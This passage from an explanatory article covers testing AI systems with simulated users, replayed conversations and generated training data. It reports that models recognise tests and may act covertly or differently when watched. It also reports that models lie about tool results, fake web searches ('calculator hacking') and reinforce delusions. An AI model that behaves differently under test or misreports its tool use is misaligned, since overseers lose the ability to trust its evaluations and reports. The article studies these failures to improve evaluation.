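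Moss and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate for the runway detector depends largely on the distributions they assumed for approach angle and distance, and they recommend learning these from flight data. Feng and colleagues call their driving estimates unbiased, meaning that they agree on average with those from their model of normal traffic. That model was based on recorded driving but mainly covers other vehicles and the shape of the road, so weighting its runs could not have produced an estimate of how often a pedestrian would be thrown in front of the car, as happened in the Cruise accident.

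A more accurate model of the world would improve estimates of how often a failure will occur. Yan, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, argue that a traffic simulator has to reproduce how often dangerous situations occur as well as what they look like, and they train one on recorded vehicle movements to do this. The simulated frequencies of the rarest events are hard to verify because the recordings contain so few such events.

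Error bars from simulation don't include this uncertainty. A million simulated runs with a 2% failure rate give a 95% interval from 1.97% to 2.03%, even if the real rate is 3.5%. In their review *Harnessing Synthetic Data from Generative AI for Statistical Inference*, Abdel-Azim, Wang and Lin (2026) warn that treating synthetic data like real observations can bias results and make them look more certain than they are.

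### Correcting many simulated runs with a few real ones

*Prediction-powered inference* measures the simulator's error on a small number of real cases and subtracts it. The tester draws a large set of cases, simulates all of them, and also runs a random sample of n in reality. With Y for a real result and S for a simulated one (1 for a failure, 0 otherwise), the estimate is

average of S over the simulated cases + average of (Y − S) over the n pairs

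Suppose 2% of 100,000 simulated runs fail. Of 200 cases run both in the simulator and in reality, 2.5% fail in the simulator and 4% fail in reality. The estimated real failure rate is 2% + (4% − 2.5%) = 3.5%. This is lower than the 4% measured on the 200 cases because those cases were slightly harder than average, as their higher simulated failure rate shows.

The uncertainty comes almost entirely from the pairs, which include eight real failures and five simulated ones. It depends on how often these are the same cases:

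| Cases that fail in both | Standard error of the estimate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.9 points |
| 4 | 1.1 points |
| 2 | 1.5 points |
| 0 | 1.8 points |

The 200 real runs alone would give an estimate of 4% with a standard error of 1.4 percentage points, so the simulator improves precision only if at least three of the five simulated failures occur in the same cases as real failures. Even if all five do, the 95% interval runs from about 1.8% to 5.2%. A simulator with the right overall failure rate but the wrong failing cases would make the estimate less precise than using the real runs alone.

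These intervals are also rough because they treat a handful of failures as if they followed a bell curve. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), which applies the method to robot arms, uses a calculation that remains valid for small samples. It computes separate intervals for the simulated average and the correction, then adds them. For a 95% interval, it assigns about 4.5 of the 5 percentage points of permitted error to the correction because there are so few real runs.

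The real cases have to be a random sample of the situations the estimate covers. Real tests on dry roads alone, for example, could give the wrong correction for rain. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) therefore has testers pick at random which robot environments to try in reality.

The method still needs real data when failures are very rare. If a car crashes once in a million trips, 200 pairs will almost certainly contain no crash in either the simulator or reality, and the correction will be zero. By the rule of three, the simulator could still miss a real crash in up to 1.5% of cases, which is 15,000 times the rate the tester wants to measure.

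## Comparing language-model tests with real use

Researchers can compare simulated customers with human ones by having people play the same role and leaving the rest of the test unchanged. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, using the 165 shop and airline tasks of τ-bench. They recruited 451 people in the United States and collected three conversations for each task. Each person read the customer's instruction, played that customer in a chat with the agent, and then rated the agent. They also had 31 language models play the same customers. The agent was GPT-5.2 in every conversation.

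The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, and reached 77.8% with the most favourable ones. A company that relied on one of these would expect the agent to fail in 22% of conversations, but it fails in 36% of those with people.

### Customers who are too helpful

In one task, a customer called Daiki Johnson wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for his name and postcode, the person playing him typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". The agent failed to find the account and asked again. Later it asked which order he meant, and he wasn't sure. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences, named the order and the refund method, and thanked the agent. It needed three messages, compared with eight for the person.

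The same differences appear across all the tasks. About 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. Polite phrases appeared in 49% of GPT-4o's messages and 15% of people's. People more often accused the agent of something, whereas simulators tended to suggest an alternative. An agent has fewer chances to go wrong when it gets complete, patient answers.

Telling the simulator to be more difficult didn't solve the problem. Zhou and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, it became less polite, as intended, but it expressed uncertainty twice as often as people did, and the agent's success rates moved further from its rates with people. The agent also failed more often with four models trained specifically to imitate users or human conversation than it did with people. Zhou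 and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following their role instructions, so a lower success rate doesn't by itself show that a simulator is realistic.

### One index from six comparisons

Zhou and colleagues combine their measurements into a *User-Sim Index* from 0 to 100. Four of its six parts compare behaviour: style (D1), how much information the customer gives and when (D2), clarification (D3), and reaction to errors (D4). Each part averages several features. If a feature has the value M for the simulator and H for people, its score is

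100 · 2 · min(M, H) / (M + H)

For short messages, GPT-4o scores 100 · 2 · 1 / (1 + 29) ≈ 7. The fifth part, Eval, measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's. The sixth uses the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. To calculate it, the researchers sort the tasks into five levels of difficulty, take the gap between the agent's success rates with simulator and people at each level, and average the gaps, counting each level by its number of tasks. The index is

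(D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + Eval + 100 · (1 − ECE)) / 6

| Customer | Style | Information | Clarification | Reaction to errors | Ratings | ECE | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other people | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 97.4 | 0.081 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 74.3 | 0.119 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 77.4 | 73.3 | 88.1 | 72.1 | 0.172 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 73.7 | 0.096 | 71.2 |

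The first row compares groups of people with each other, so 92.7 is a realistic ceiling. DeepSeek-V3.1 came closest to it with 76.0.

The index alone is not enough to choose a simulator. GPT-4o has the lowest index of the three models in the table, mainly because of its style and its reactions to errors, but agents' success rates with it are the closest to their success rates with people. Its ECE of 0.096 is hardly worse than the 0.081 between groups of people. GPT-4o would therefore be the best choice for estimating how often an agent completes its tasks, but a poor choice for finding out how the agent copes with three-word answers.

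The study also casts doubt on τ-bench's failure check, which compares the final database with the expected one. People judged the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the check marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it marked as successes. People can also misjudge success, because a customer can't see whether the agent changed the wrong order. The participants were paid volunteers playing customers, and someone who has actually lost money may be less patient.

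In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) separately tested GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's shop tasks. The agent succeeded in 67.0% of runs when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. The researchers then had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria play the customer in 18 of the tasks. On tasks that the agent had failed in all five simulated runs, it succeeded with 30.8% of the American participants. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded with only 39.0% of those participants.

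The way the tasks were selected explains some of the first difference. An agent that solves a task 20% of the time will fail it five times in a row in about a third of cases (0.8⁵), so it will tend to do better the next time anyway on tasks picked because it failed them five times. Selection can't easily explain the second difference, although there were only three tasks at each level of difficulty.

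Seshadri and colleagues also found that the agent succeeded with 50.6% of participants who spoke Standard American English, but only 39.4% of those who spoke African American Vernacular English. The simulator's errors were also larger for the second group. A test with one standard simulated customer would not reveal that the agent serves some customers worse than others.

### Choosing between versions of a live agent

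A simulator that overstates success can still identify the better of two agents. The bank Nubank tested this on agents that help its customers with bank cards. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) compares 1,000 real conversations with 250 simulated ones for each of four deployed versions. A judge model checked both sets for five kinds of failure, and the versions' average scores in simulation correlated highly with their average scores in real use. But with only four versions, a random ranking would put them in the right order one time in 24.

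Nubank then used the simulator to choose a new model for the agent from 29 configurations, running over 16,000 simulated conversations. In a live comparison, the chosen model raised the share of customers who finished without asking for human support by 8.82 percentage points, and customer satisfaction didn't change significantly. This is good evidence that the simulator can be used to find an improvement. But Nubank tested only the chosen configuration live, so the result doesn't show how many of the rejected ones would have done better. Two of the paper's authors work for the company that makes the simulator.

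### When a model recognises a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave unusually well because it expects to be checked, or unusually badly because it expects no real consequences. In either case, the measured failure rate does not apply to real use.

One way to measure whether models can tell tests from real use is to ask them. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model answered several questions about whether a transcript came from a test, and the transcript's score was the share of answers saying that it did. A model's *AUROC* is the chance that a random test transcript scores higher than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models' AUROCs were between 0.76 and 0.89, and the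 newest closed model from each company did better than its predecessors.

Question wording that works well for one model can be nearly useless for another, so Li and colleagues chose up to five questions for each model from a list of 20. In their study, every model rated transcripts written by Claude models as more like real use. If a study takes its real conversations from one company's models and its tests from another's, part of the apparent awareness may only reflect a difference in writing style.

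A model that can recognise a test when asked may not do so unprompted. Researchers can look for unprompted recognition in the model's written reasoning, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. They can also train a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to distinguish test prompts from real ones using the model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that such probes did this with an AUROC above 0.7 in all six models studied. Probing requires access to the model's internals, and it can show that the information is present but not that the model uses it.

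Experiments have produced conflicting results on how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes two experiments in which researchers edited a model's reasoning. Schoen and colleagues found that adding or removing remarks about being in a test changed how often a model acted covertly. Knecht and colleagues found at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities that vary independently. The mere possibility that recognition changes behaviour can make a test unusable. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a new model because the model remarked too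 often that it was in a test.

### Replaying real conversations

Testers can avoid many of the signs of a test by starting from conversations that really happened. OpenAI's researchers call their version of this *deployment simulation*. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps. Suppose that GPT-5.2 is in use and OpenAI is about to release GPT-5.4:

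1. The researchers pick random user messages from recent conversations with GPT-5.2. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. GPT-5.4 writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. A judge model with fixed instructions counts each listed kind. Its share of the replies is the forecast.
5. After the release, the same judge model counts the same kinds in real conversations with GPT-5.4.

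The last step, which most safety tests lack, shows whether the forecast was right, but it doesn't check the judge's accuracy. If the judge misses half of all lies in both the replayed and the real conversations, both measured rates will be half the true rates, and the forecast may still look perfect.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four GPT-5-series models, from August 2025 to March 2026. They included only users who allow OpenAI to use their data, and left out business customers, software developers' traffic and conversations with attached files. The forecasts therefore provide little evidence about those uses.

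Replayed conversations looked much more like real use than conventional tests did. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and 98.9% to 100% of conventional tests. It often relied on obvious clues, such as exam questions or a request for a file called solution.py. The real conversations it mistook for tests mostly came from users trying out the model or wanting help with schoolwork.

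The researchers also searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for *metagaming*, or reasoning about how somebody will check or grade its work. They found it in 0.12% of real conversations, 0.076% of replayed ones and between 0.84% and 76% of conventional tests, depending on the type. Explicit remarks about being in an alignment test were also rarer in replay than in real use (0.007% against 0.018%). A commenter on a forum post about *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggested that failing tools and other surprises prompt such remarks. If replay has fewer of these, it may look less like a test than real use does.

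In this comparison, GPT-5.2 wrote both the earlier replies and the new one. In an actual forecast, an older model has written the earlier replies, and the new model may notice the difference. Li and colleagues independently tested an earlier description of the replay method. They had models rewrite up to the last nine messages of a conversation, but who originally wrote the messages still affected whether the conversation looked like a test. They recommend using conversations with models from the same family. OpenAI can do this easily, but an outsider with old ChatGPT conversations can't do it for another company's model.

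### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI already had a set of difficult prompts, taken from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. Williams and colleagues compared replay with these prompts on nine kinds of forbidden content over three releases, for a total of 27 changes between models. In 13 of these, the rate in real use rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13, and the difficult prompts did so in seven.

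Three of the difficult prompts' six wrong predictions concerned extremism. No model had failed any of the extremism prompts, so these prompts predicted no change, which counted as wrong each time. Without extremism, replay was right in nine of the ten remaining cases and the difficult prompts in seven, so the comparison still favours replay, but less clearly. Over all 27 changes, including the small ones, replay was right 20 times and the difficult prompts 16 times.

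Replay also forecasts the rates themselves. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median error was a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a real rate of 10 would be 15 or about 7. Here are six of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
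| Lying about tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Reinforcing delusions or mania | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The real rates in the fourth row are far below those that Bloom found for some 2025 models in conversations with simulated deluded users.

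The worst forecast, in the last row, was for *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. This was 21 times as common as predicted. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would do it as often as GPT-5.2 did would have been wrong by a factor of only about three.

Replay was closer to the real rate than an assumption of no change for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but on average its forecasts scored no better (p = 0.66). It was closer for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for three of the other nine. Williams and colleagues emphasise the large changes, which matter most for a decision about release. But nobody knows beforehand which rates will change, and an assumption of no change is bound to do badly on behaviours selected because they changed.

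The researchers registered a first set of forecasts on March 6, before the release of GPT-5.4. After the release they made the simulation more realistic, and on April 20 they registered new forecasts without having seen the results. The first set did not clearly outperform either the assumption of no change (p = 0.64) or the difficult prompts (p = 0.13). The second set outperformed the difficult prompts, but the researchers later found an error that had made those prompts look worse than they were. Replay still outperformed them after the error was corrected (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues say that this last result shouldn't count as confirmation, because they made the correction after seeing the outcome.

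Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and a later replay of that release showed that the audit for new kinds of misbehaviour would have revealed it in time. The researchers know of no other new kind from that period, so this one success provides little evidence of how many others an audit would catch.

### Old openings or an inaccurate environment

A forecast can be wrong because users write different things to the new model, or because the simulated environment makes the model behave differently. After the release, researchers can separate the two by replaying conversations with GPT-5.4 itself. Write F for the original forecast, which used openings from GPT-5.2, S for the rate when GPT-5.4 continues openings from its own conversations, and R for the real rate. Then

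R / F = (S / F) · (R / S)

S/F is the effect of the openings, because the model and the simulation are the same for S and F. R/S is the effect of the environment. In an invented example with F = 10, S = 20 and R = 12, S/F is 2 and R/S is 0.6. The forecast is wrong by a factor of only 1.2, because these two larger errors partly cancel.

For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. Without its effect, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect they generated the replies with different software from what ChatGPT's users get, and say they have since fixed this. This is encouraging because a developer can repair its own software more easily than it can predict what users will ask. The developer can also check for this problem before releasing a new model by comparing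 the old model's replayed and real conversations.

The openings still matter, because rates often varied more from week to week with the same model than between one model and the next, although changes to the model's instructions may have contributed. The researchers drew their openings from a long period and now think the most recent conversations would have been better.

### Imitating the tools of a coding agent

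A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, and their results depend on files and websites that have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model use the real systems could also cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.4 invent the tool results. They tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to its coding agent, with GPT-5.5 as the model being tested.

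The tool simulator had access to the original conversation, so it could repeat an old result when GPT-5.5 made the same call. It also had a copy of the code from the time of the conversation, in which it could run commands that needed no network. It could look up results of similar calls in other conversations and read from network services without changing anything.

To measure realism, they showed another copy of GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. It chose the simulated one in 11.6% of cases without the aids and in 49.5% with all four, almost exactly the 50% expected from guessing. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own tasks in this environment, it also misbehaved at rates similar to the real ones.

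The experiment used only tasks for which OpenAI had the complete code, which few outside testers will have. GPT-5.4 was also both the simulator and the detector, so it may have missed mistakes of its own that a person or a different model might notice. The first of the aids also becomes less useful the more the new model's actions differ from the old one's, which is most likely when the new model is much more capable.

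### Replay with public conversations

Outsiders can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Across three GPT-5 models, forecasts from WildChat were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models was better in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning either. When Williams and colleagues hid the reasoning from the judge, the average error for misbehaviour such as lying about tools rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though this difference may be due to chance.

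WildChat isn't a typical sample of current use. About two thirds of the conversations that Sheahan and Carroll replayed had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Even so, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking about as often in replay as in real use, although the original conversations were with models that didn't have this fault. Old conversations can therefore reveal a new failure if they contain the kind of request that triggers it.

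Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare models from four companies, with a judge model flagging apparent misalignment. Eleven of these models also had published scores from Petri, which generates high-stakes scenarios. The two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. This could mean that behaviour in ordinary conversations predicts behaviour in high-stakes ones. Sheahan and Carroll consider it at least as possible that Petri's overall score mostly reflects common faults, such as giving in to users or making things up. In that case, the agreement would be weak evidence about rare, serious failures. Nobody has checked either ranking against real conversations with the other companies' models.

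### What replay can't reach

Like any random sample, a replay will probably miss very rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure failures rarer than one in 200,000 messages. Importance sampling could lower the limit by replaying risky openings more often and weighting the results, but only if somebody can tell which openings are risky.

More old conversations would not help test uses that don't exist yet. If a new model can make payments and the old one could not, the old conversations contain no payments to test it on. Attackers may also send the new model messages that nobody had a reason to send the old one.

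Replay also covers only one reply at a time. Suppose a user tells GPT-5.2 about being in telepathic contact with a pet, and GPT-5.2 steers the conversation back to reality. If GPT-5.4 takes over at the fifth message, it inherits that conversation. Had GPT-5.4 replied from the start, it might have encouraged the belief, but the replay may never show what it would say after doing so for four replies. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve forecasts of overall rates, but a few escalating conversations would hardly affect those rates. To find such conversations, testers still need a simulated user that can start with the first message and continue over several turns, as in Bloom and Petri.

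## Training vision and control systems on generated data

Once testers know where a system fails, developers usually try to repair it by training it on more cases like the ones it fails on. They have to choose which cases to add and whether to optimize for average or worst-case performance on them.

### Average loss and worst loss

The *loss* L measures how wrong an answer is, and training adjusts a network's parameters θ to make it small. With data augmentation, the developer draws a random alteration a from a set A, applies it to a training picture x with the correct label y, and minimises the average loss:

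min over θ of E[ average over a in A of L(f_θ(a(x)), y) ]

Here f_θ is the network, and E is the average over training pictures. *Adversarial training* replaces the average over alterations with the maximum:

min over θ of E[ max over a in A of L(f_θ(a(x)), y) ]

Suppose a network can tell cats from dogs by their fur or by their outline. On unaltered pictures, fur gives the right answer 95% of the time and outline 85%. A contains ten alterations. Nine change neither clue, and one reverses the fur clue, so that cat fur looks like dog fur. In the last column, a picture counts as correct only if the answer is right under all ten alterations:

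| Clue | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Average over ten alterations | Worst alteration for each picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 95% | 86% | 0% |
| Outline | 85% | 85% | 85% |

If the loss is the error rate, augmentation leads the network to rely on fur, while adversarial training leads it to rely on outline, which lowers ordinary accuracy by ten points. If two of the ten alterations reversed the fur clue, the average accuracy from relying on fur would drop to 77%, and augmentation would also lead the network to rely on outline, with the same ten-point drop. The effect of augmentation on ordinary accuracy therefore depends on how often harmful alterations come up in training, whereas adversarial training causes the full drop even if only one alteration is harmful and it is rare.

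A usually contains every change that moves each colour value (0 to 255) in a picture by at most 8. Nobody can try them all, so the developer searches for a harmful one. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) describe the usual method in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. The method starts with a small random change and calculates whether raising or lowering each colour value would increase the loss. It then moves every value by 2 in the direction that increases the loss, reduces any total change above 8 to 8, and repeats. With ten steps, each round of training takes about nine times as much computation as usual.

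Adversarially trained networks also do worse on ordinary pictures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared them with normally trained networks of the same design. Their accuracy was lower by an average of 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, and 14.0 points on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. On ImageNet, where the limit was 4 instead of 8, it was 8.5 points lower. Some of the adversarially trained networks had used extra data, so these figures may understate how much adversarial training reduces accuracy.

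### AugMix

Augmentation can improve accuracy on damaged pictures without this loss. A well-known example is AugMix, which Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues introduced in 2019. Strong alterations can make a picture unrecognisable, so AugMix blends several altered versions with the original:

1. Make three copies of the picture and apply one to three random operations to each, such as rotating it or reducing the number of colours.
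2. Average the copies with random weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ that add up to 1.
3. Blend the result with the original, using a random share m between 0 and 1.

With c₁, c₂ and c₃ for the three chains of operations, the new picture is

x′ = m · x + (1 − m) · [w₁c₁(x) + w₂c₂(x) + w₃c₃(x)]

AugMix makes two such pictures from each original and penalises the network for answering them differently. Let p, p′ and p″ be the network's probabilities for the original and the two blends, and M their average. The penalty is

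[KL(p‖M) + KL(p′‖M) + KL(p″‖M)] / 3

where KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the network gives "cat" a probability of 90% on all three pictures, the penalty is zero. With two classes and probabilities of 90%, 50% and 40%, it is about 0.11. This is a metamorphic relation turned into a training objective, since the answer should stay the same when the picture changes slightly.

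Hendrycks and colleagues left out of AugMix, their augmentation method, any operations that closely resembled the corruptions in ImageNet-C, a test set of damaged photographs. Training with AugMix still lowered a ResNet-50's mean corruption error by about 12 percentage points, and the network also made slightly fewer errors on clean photographs. Training on one kind of damage can therefore help with another, at least when both are mild changes to the whole picture. Such training would do little to help a car recognise a person lying on the road if its training pictures showed only people standing up.

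### Why generated pictures help against attacks

Even with augmentation, a network in adversarial training eventually gets worse on attacked test pictures while it keeps improving on attacked training pictures. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) found a gap of almost 60 percentage points between training and test accuracy under attack at the end of training on CIFAR-10, because the network had largely memorised the 50,000 training pictures.

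They therefore added pictures from a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from random noise and removes it step by step. *Robust accuracy* in the table is the share of test pictures that the network still classifies correctly after AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks:

| Generated pictures | Best robust accuracy during training | Robust accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4% | 45.3% |
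| 100,000 | 58.9% | 53.4% |
| 500,000 | 62.8% | 62.8% |
| 1 million | 63.4% | 63.5% |
| 50 million | 64.5% | 64.5% |

All five networks trained for the same number of steps, so the improvement comes from training on more unique pictures. Wang and colleagues attribute the small gains beyond 500,000 pictures to the network's limited size. The length of training also matters, because if 70% of the training pictures are generated, 400 passes of 50,000 pictures use only 14 million generated ones, and the network never trained on most of the 50 million.

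The generator had learned what cats and trucks look like only from the same 50,000 pictures. Its pictures probably help because they fill the gaps between the originals and make memorising harder. Altering the originals was less useful. Once the training set included a million generated pictures, none of five more elaborate augmentation methods gave higher robust accuracy than simple cropping and mirroring.

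The quality of the generated pictures also affected robust accuracy. Wang and colleagues measured quality with the *Fréchet inception distance* (FID), which compares statistics of generated and real pictures and is lower when they are more alike. A million pictures made in five denoising steps had an FID of 35.5 and gave a robust accuracy of 57.8%, which was still higher than without generated pictures. With 20 steps, the FID was 1.8 and robust accuracy was 63.4%.

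A larger network, trained for longer with 50 million generated pictures, reached 70.7% robust accuracy and 93.3% ordinary accuracy. The previous best network trained without outside data reached 66.1% and 88.7%, even though it used 100 million pictures from an older generator. Better data thus improved both kinds of accuracy, whereas adjusting the training objective usually raises one and lowers the other.

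Progress since then has been slow. Bartoldson and colleagues used 300 million generated pictures to reach 74% robust accuracy. In July 2026, the best CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench, the usual public leaderboard, had 75.3% robust accuracy and 93.6% ordinary accuracy, according to Bunzel. The best network without adversarial training gets 99.5% of ordinary pictures right, so the robust one makes about 13 times as many mistakes on them. RobustBench's newest entry dates from 2024, so researchers may have done better elsewhere. Its best robust accuracies on harder datasets are 44.8% on CIFAR-100 and 62.1% on ImageNet.

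More generated data probably won't close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues used results from networks of different sizes, trained on different amounts of data, to predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would level off near 90%. People in a small study also classified only about 90% of the attacked pictures correctly, because some attacks had changed a picture so much that its original label no longer fitted. Even getting a network near 90% by scaling up would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 modern graphics chips.

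AutoAttack can also miss a harmful change that a stronger attack would find. Some researchers therefore design networks for which they can prove that no change within the limit alters the answer. *LipNeXt* (2026) reports that enlarging such a network improved its ordinary accuracy but lowered the share of pictures for which such a proof was possible. The team added diffusion-generated pictures to correct this.

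These results concern tiny changes to colour values, which an attacker may make but a camera is unlikely to produce by chance. For most failures in driving or factory inspection, a developer needs pictures with different contents.

### Repairing the failures that a search finds

Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, turned the search for failures and the training that follows into a loop. They worked with squeezeDet, a network that detects cars in road pictures:

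1. A program chooses a road, one to three cars, their positions, and settings such as brightness and contrast.
2. It pastes pictures of the cars onto a picture of the road, so it knows the correct answer.
3. The network looks for the cars. A picture is a *counterexample* if *precision* (the share of the network's detections that are correct) or *recall* (the share of cars it finds) is below 75%.
4. The developers add counterexamples to the training data, retrain the network and search again.

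The original network had trained on 1,500 random pictures and reached about 98% precision and recall on 750 others. Dreossi and colleagues then collected counterexamples with several search methods, using half for training and half for testing. Averaged over their five test sets, the results were:

| Change to the training data | Precision on counterexamples | Recall on counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
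| None | 60% | 72% |
| Half of the 1,500 pictures cropped, mirrored or blurred | 65% | 76% |
| 750 counterexamples from random search | 74% | 86% |
| 750 counterexamples from evenly spread search | 76% | 85% |
| 750 counterexamples from cross-entropy search | 76% | 78% |

The network trained on counterexamples from random search gained about ten points more in both precision and recall than the network trained on altered pictures. Both were tested on pictures that the original network had got wrong, so some improvement was likely for each, but that would not by itself explain the difference between them.

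The cross-entropy search, which concentrates on the kinds of cases that have already failed, improved recall much less than the other searches, possibly because its counterexamples were too similar to one another. This problem also affects failure counts.

Random and evenly spread search worked about equally well, so the benefit seems to come mainly from selecting failures. Confirming that would have required adding 750 new random pictures without checking whether the network failed on them. The altered pictures are a weaker comparison because they show the same cars on the same roads as the originals. In a related experiment, random search found 103 counterexamples in 10,000 attempts. At that rate, 750 random pictures would contain only about eight.

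Dreossi and colleagues also recorded the contents of each counterexample and searched for patterns. Among 500 counterexamples, 13 showed a forest road with one white car driving away and the other cars facing the camera, so they concluded that the network missed white cars driving away on forest roads. But 13 is a small share, and it suggests a weakness only if such scenes made up an even smaller share of all the generated pictures. Using these patterns to focus the search on car models, backgrounds and settings that often occurred in failures produced 329 counterexamples in 10,000 attempts instead of 103. Adding 250 pictures generated this way improved the network nearly as much as adding 750 counterexamples from random search.

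The researchers then repeated the loop. Finding counterexamples took about 6 hours in the first round, 14 in the second and 26 in the third, and they gave up on the fourth after more than 50. They took the increasing time as an informal sign that the network was improving, and its results on the original test pictures didn't get worse. But all the test pictures came from the same program, which had only 35 roads and 36 car models, so the network may have become very good at finding pasted cars without improving as much on real roads.

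Jain, Lawrence and colleagues proposed a way to find such patterns without a list of scene contents in 2022. They take labelled pictures of one class and use CLIP to turn each into an embedding e. A simple classifier then looks for weights w and a constant b such that

w · e + b

is positive for pictures that the network got right and negative for those it got wrong. The direction in which this score falls is a *failure direction*. CLIP also gives similar embeddings to pictures and matching descriptions, so the researchers can look for the description with the lowest score, such as "a white car in a forest". A text-to-image model can then generate training pictures from it.

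This works only if the failures have something in common that CLIP represents. If a network fails on white cars in forests and black cars in tunnels, a single direction may not describe either group. The generated pictures can also have the wrong labels, as in the tests that kept only pictures a model got wrong. Wrong labels do more harm in training than in testing because the network learns from them.

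### Rare defects and nearly solved tasks

Generated training pictures are useful in factories because most parts have no defects and labelling the few defective ones takes an expert. Sinha and colleagues describe a test of detecting scratches on a glossy toy car. Detectors trained only on real pictures failed badly with fewer than half of the available pictures. With rendered scratches added, a tenth of the real pictures was enough for good results, and half gave better results than all the real pictures alone. Detectors trained only on rendered pictures did clearly worse than those trained on the full real set.

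Developers had to train a strawberry-picking robot's vision system entirely on rendered strawberries, because people can't label a fruit's exact position and angle by hand. The system was about as accurate on a small onboard computer as on a powerful graphics card, but took about 50 milliseconds per picture instead of 25. That is fast enough to use on a robot, but the comparison doesn't show how well the system works in a real strawberry field.

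Generated data help less when real pictures are plentiful. In *SynSur*, Kühn, Pommeranz and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to add defects to pictures of intact parts. They adapted the generator to 100 real defects, made 1,000 candidates and kept the 420 that looked most convincing, which took about eight hours on one graphics chip. They then trained three detectors to find small pits on metal spindles and measured *average precision* (AP), a score from 0 to 1 that rises when a detector finds more defects, raises fewer false alarms and marks the defect areas more accurately.

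Each detector trained on all the real pictures plus generated ones, in four combinations of data volume and training time. One detector, YOLOv26, reached an average precision (AP) of 0.667 at best, compared with 0.652 when trained on real pictures alone. However, only three of the twelve combinations of detector and training settings improved on the same detector trained on real pictures alone. Seven of the twelve did so on a more lenient score that accepts roughly placed boxes. The generated pictures may therefore have helped the detectors find pits but not locate their edges precisely.

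The second task was finding scratches on phone screens. Training on real pictures alone gave an AP of 0.953, and adding generated pictures to the full real set gave at most 0.934. Sinha and colleagues conclude that generated data help mainly where real data haven't already solved the task. This is to be expected on the lenient score, where the detector trained on real pictures already had 0.995 and could have gained at most 0.005.

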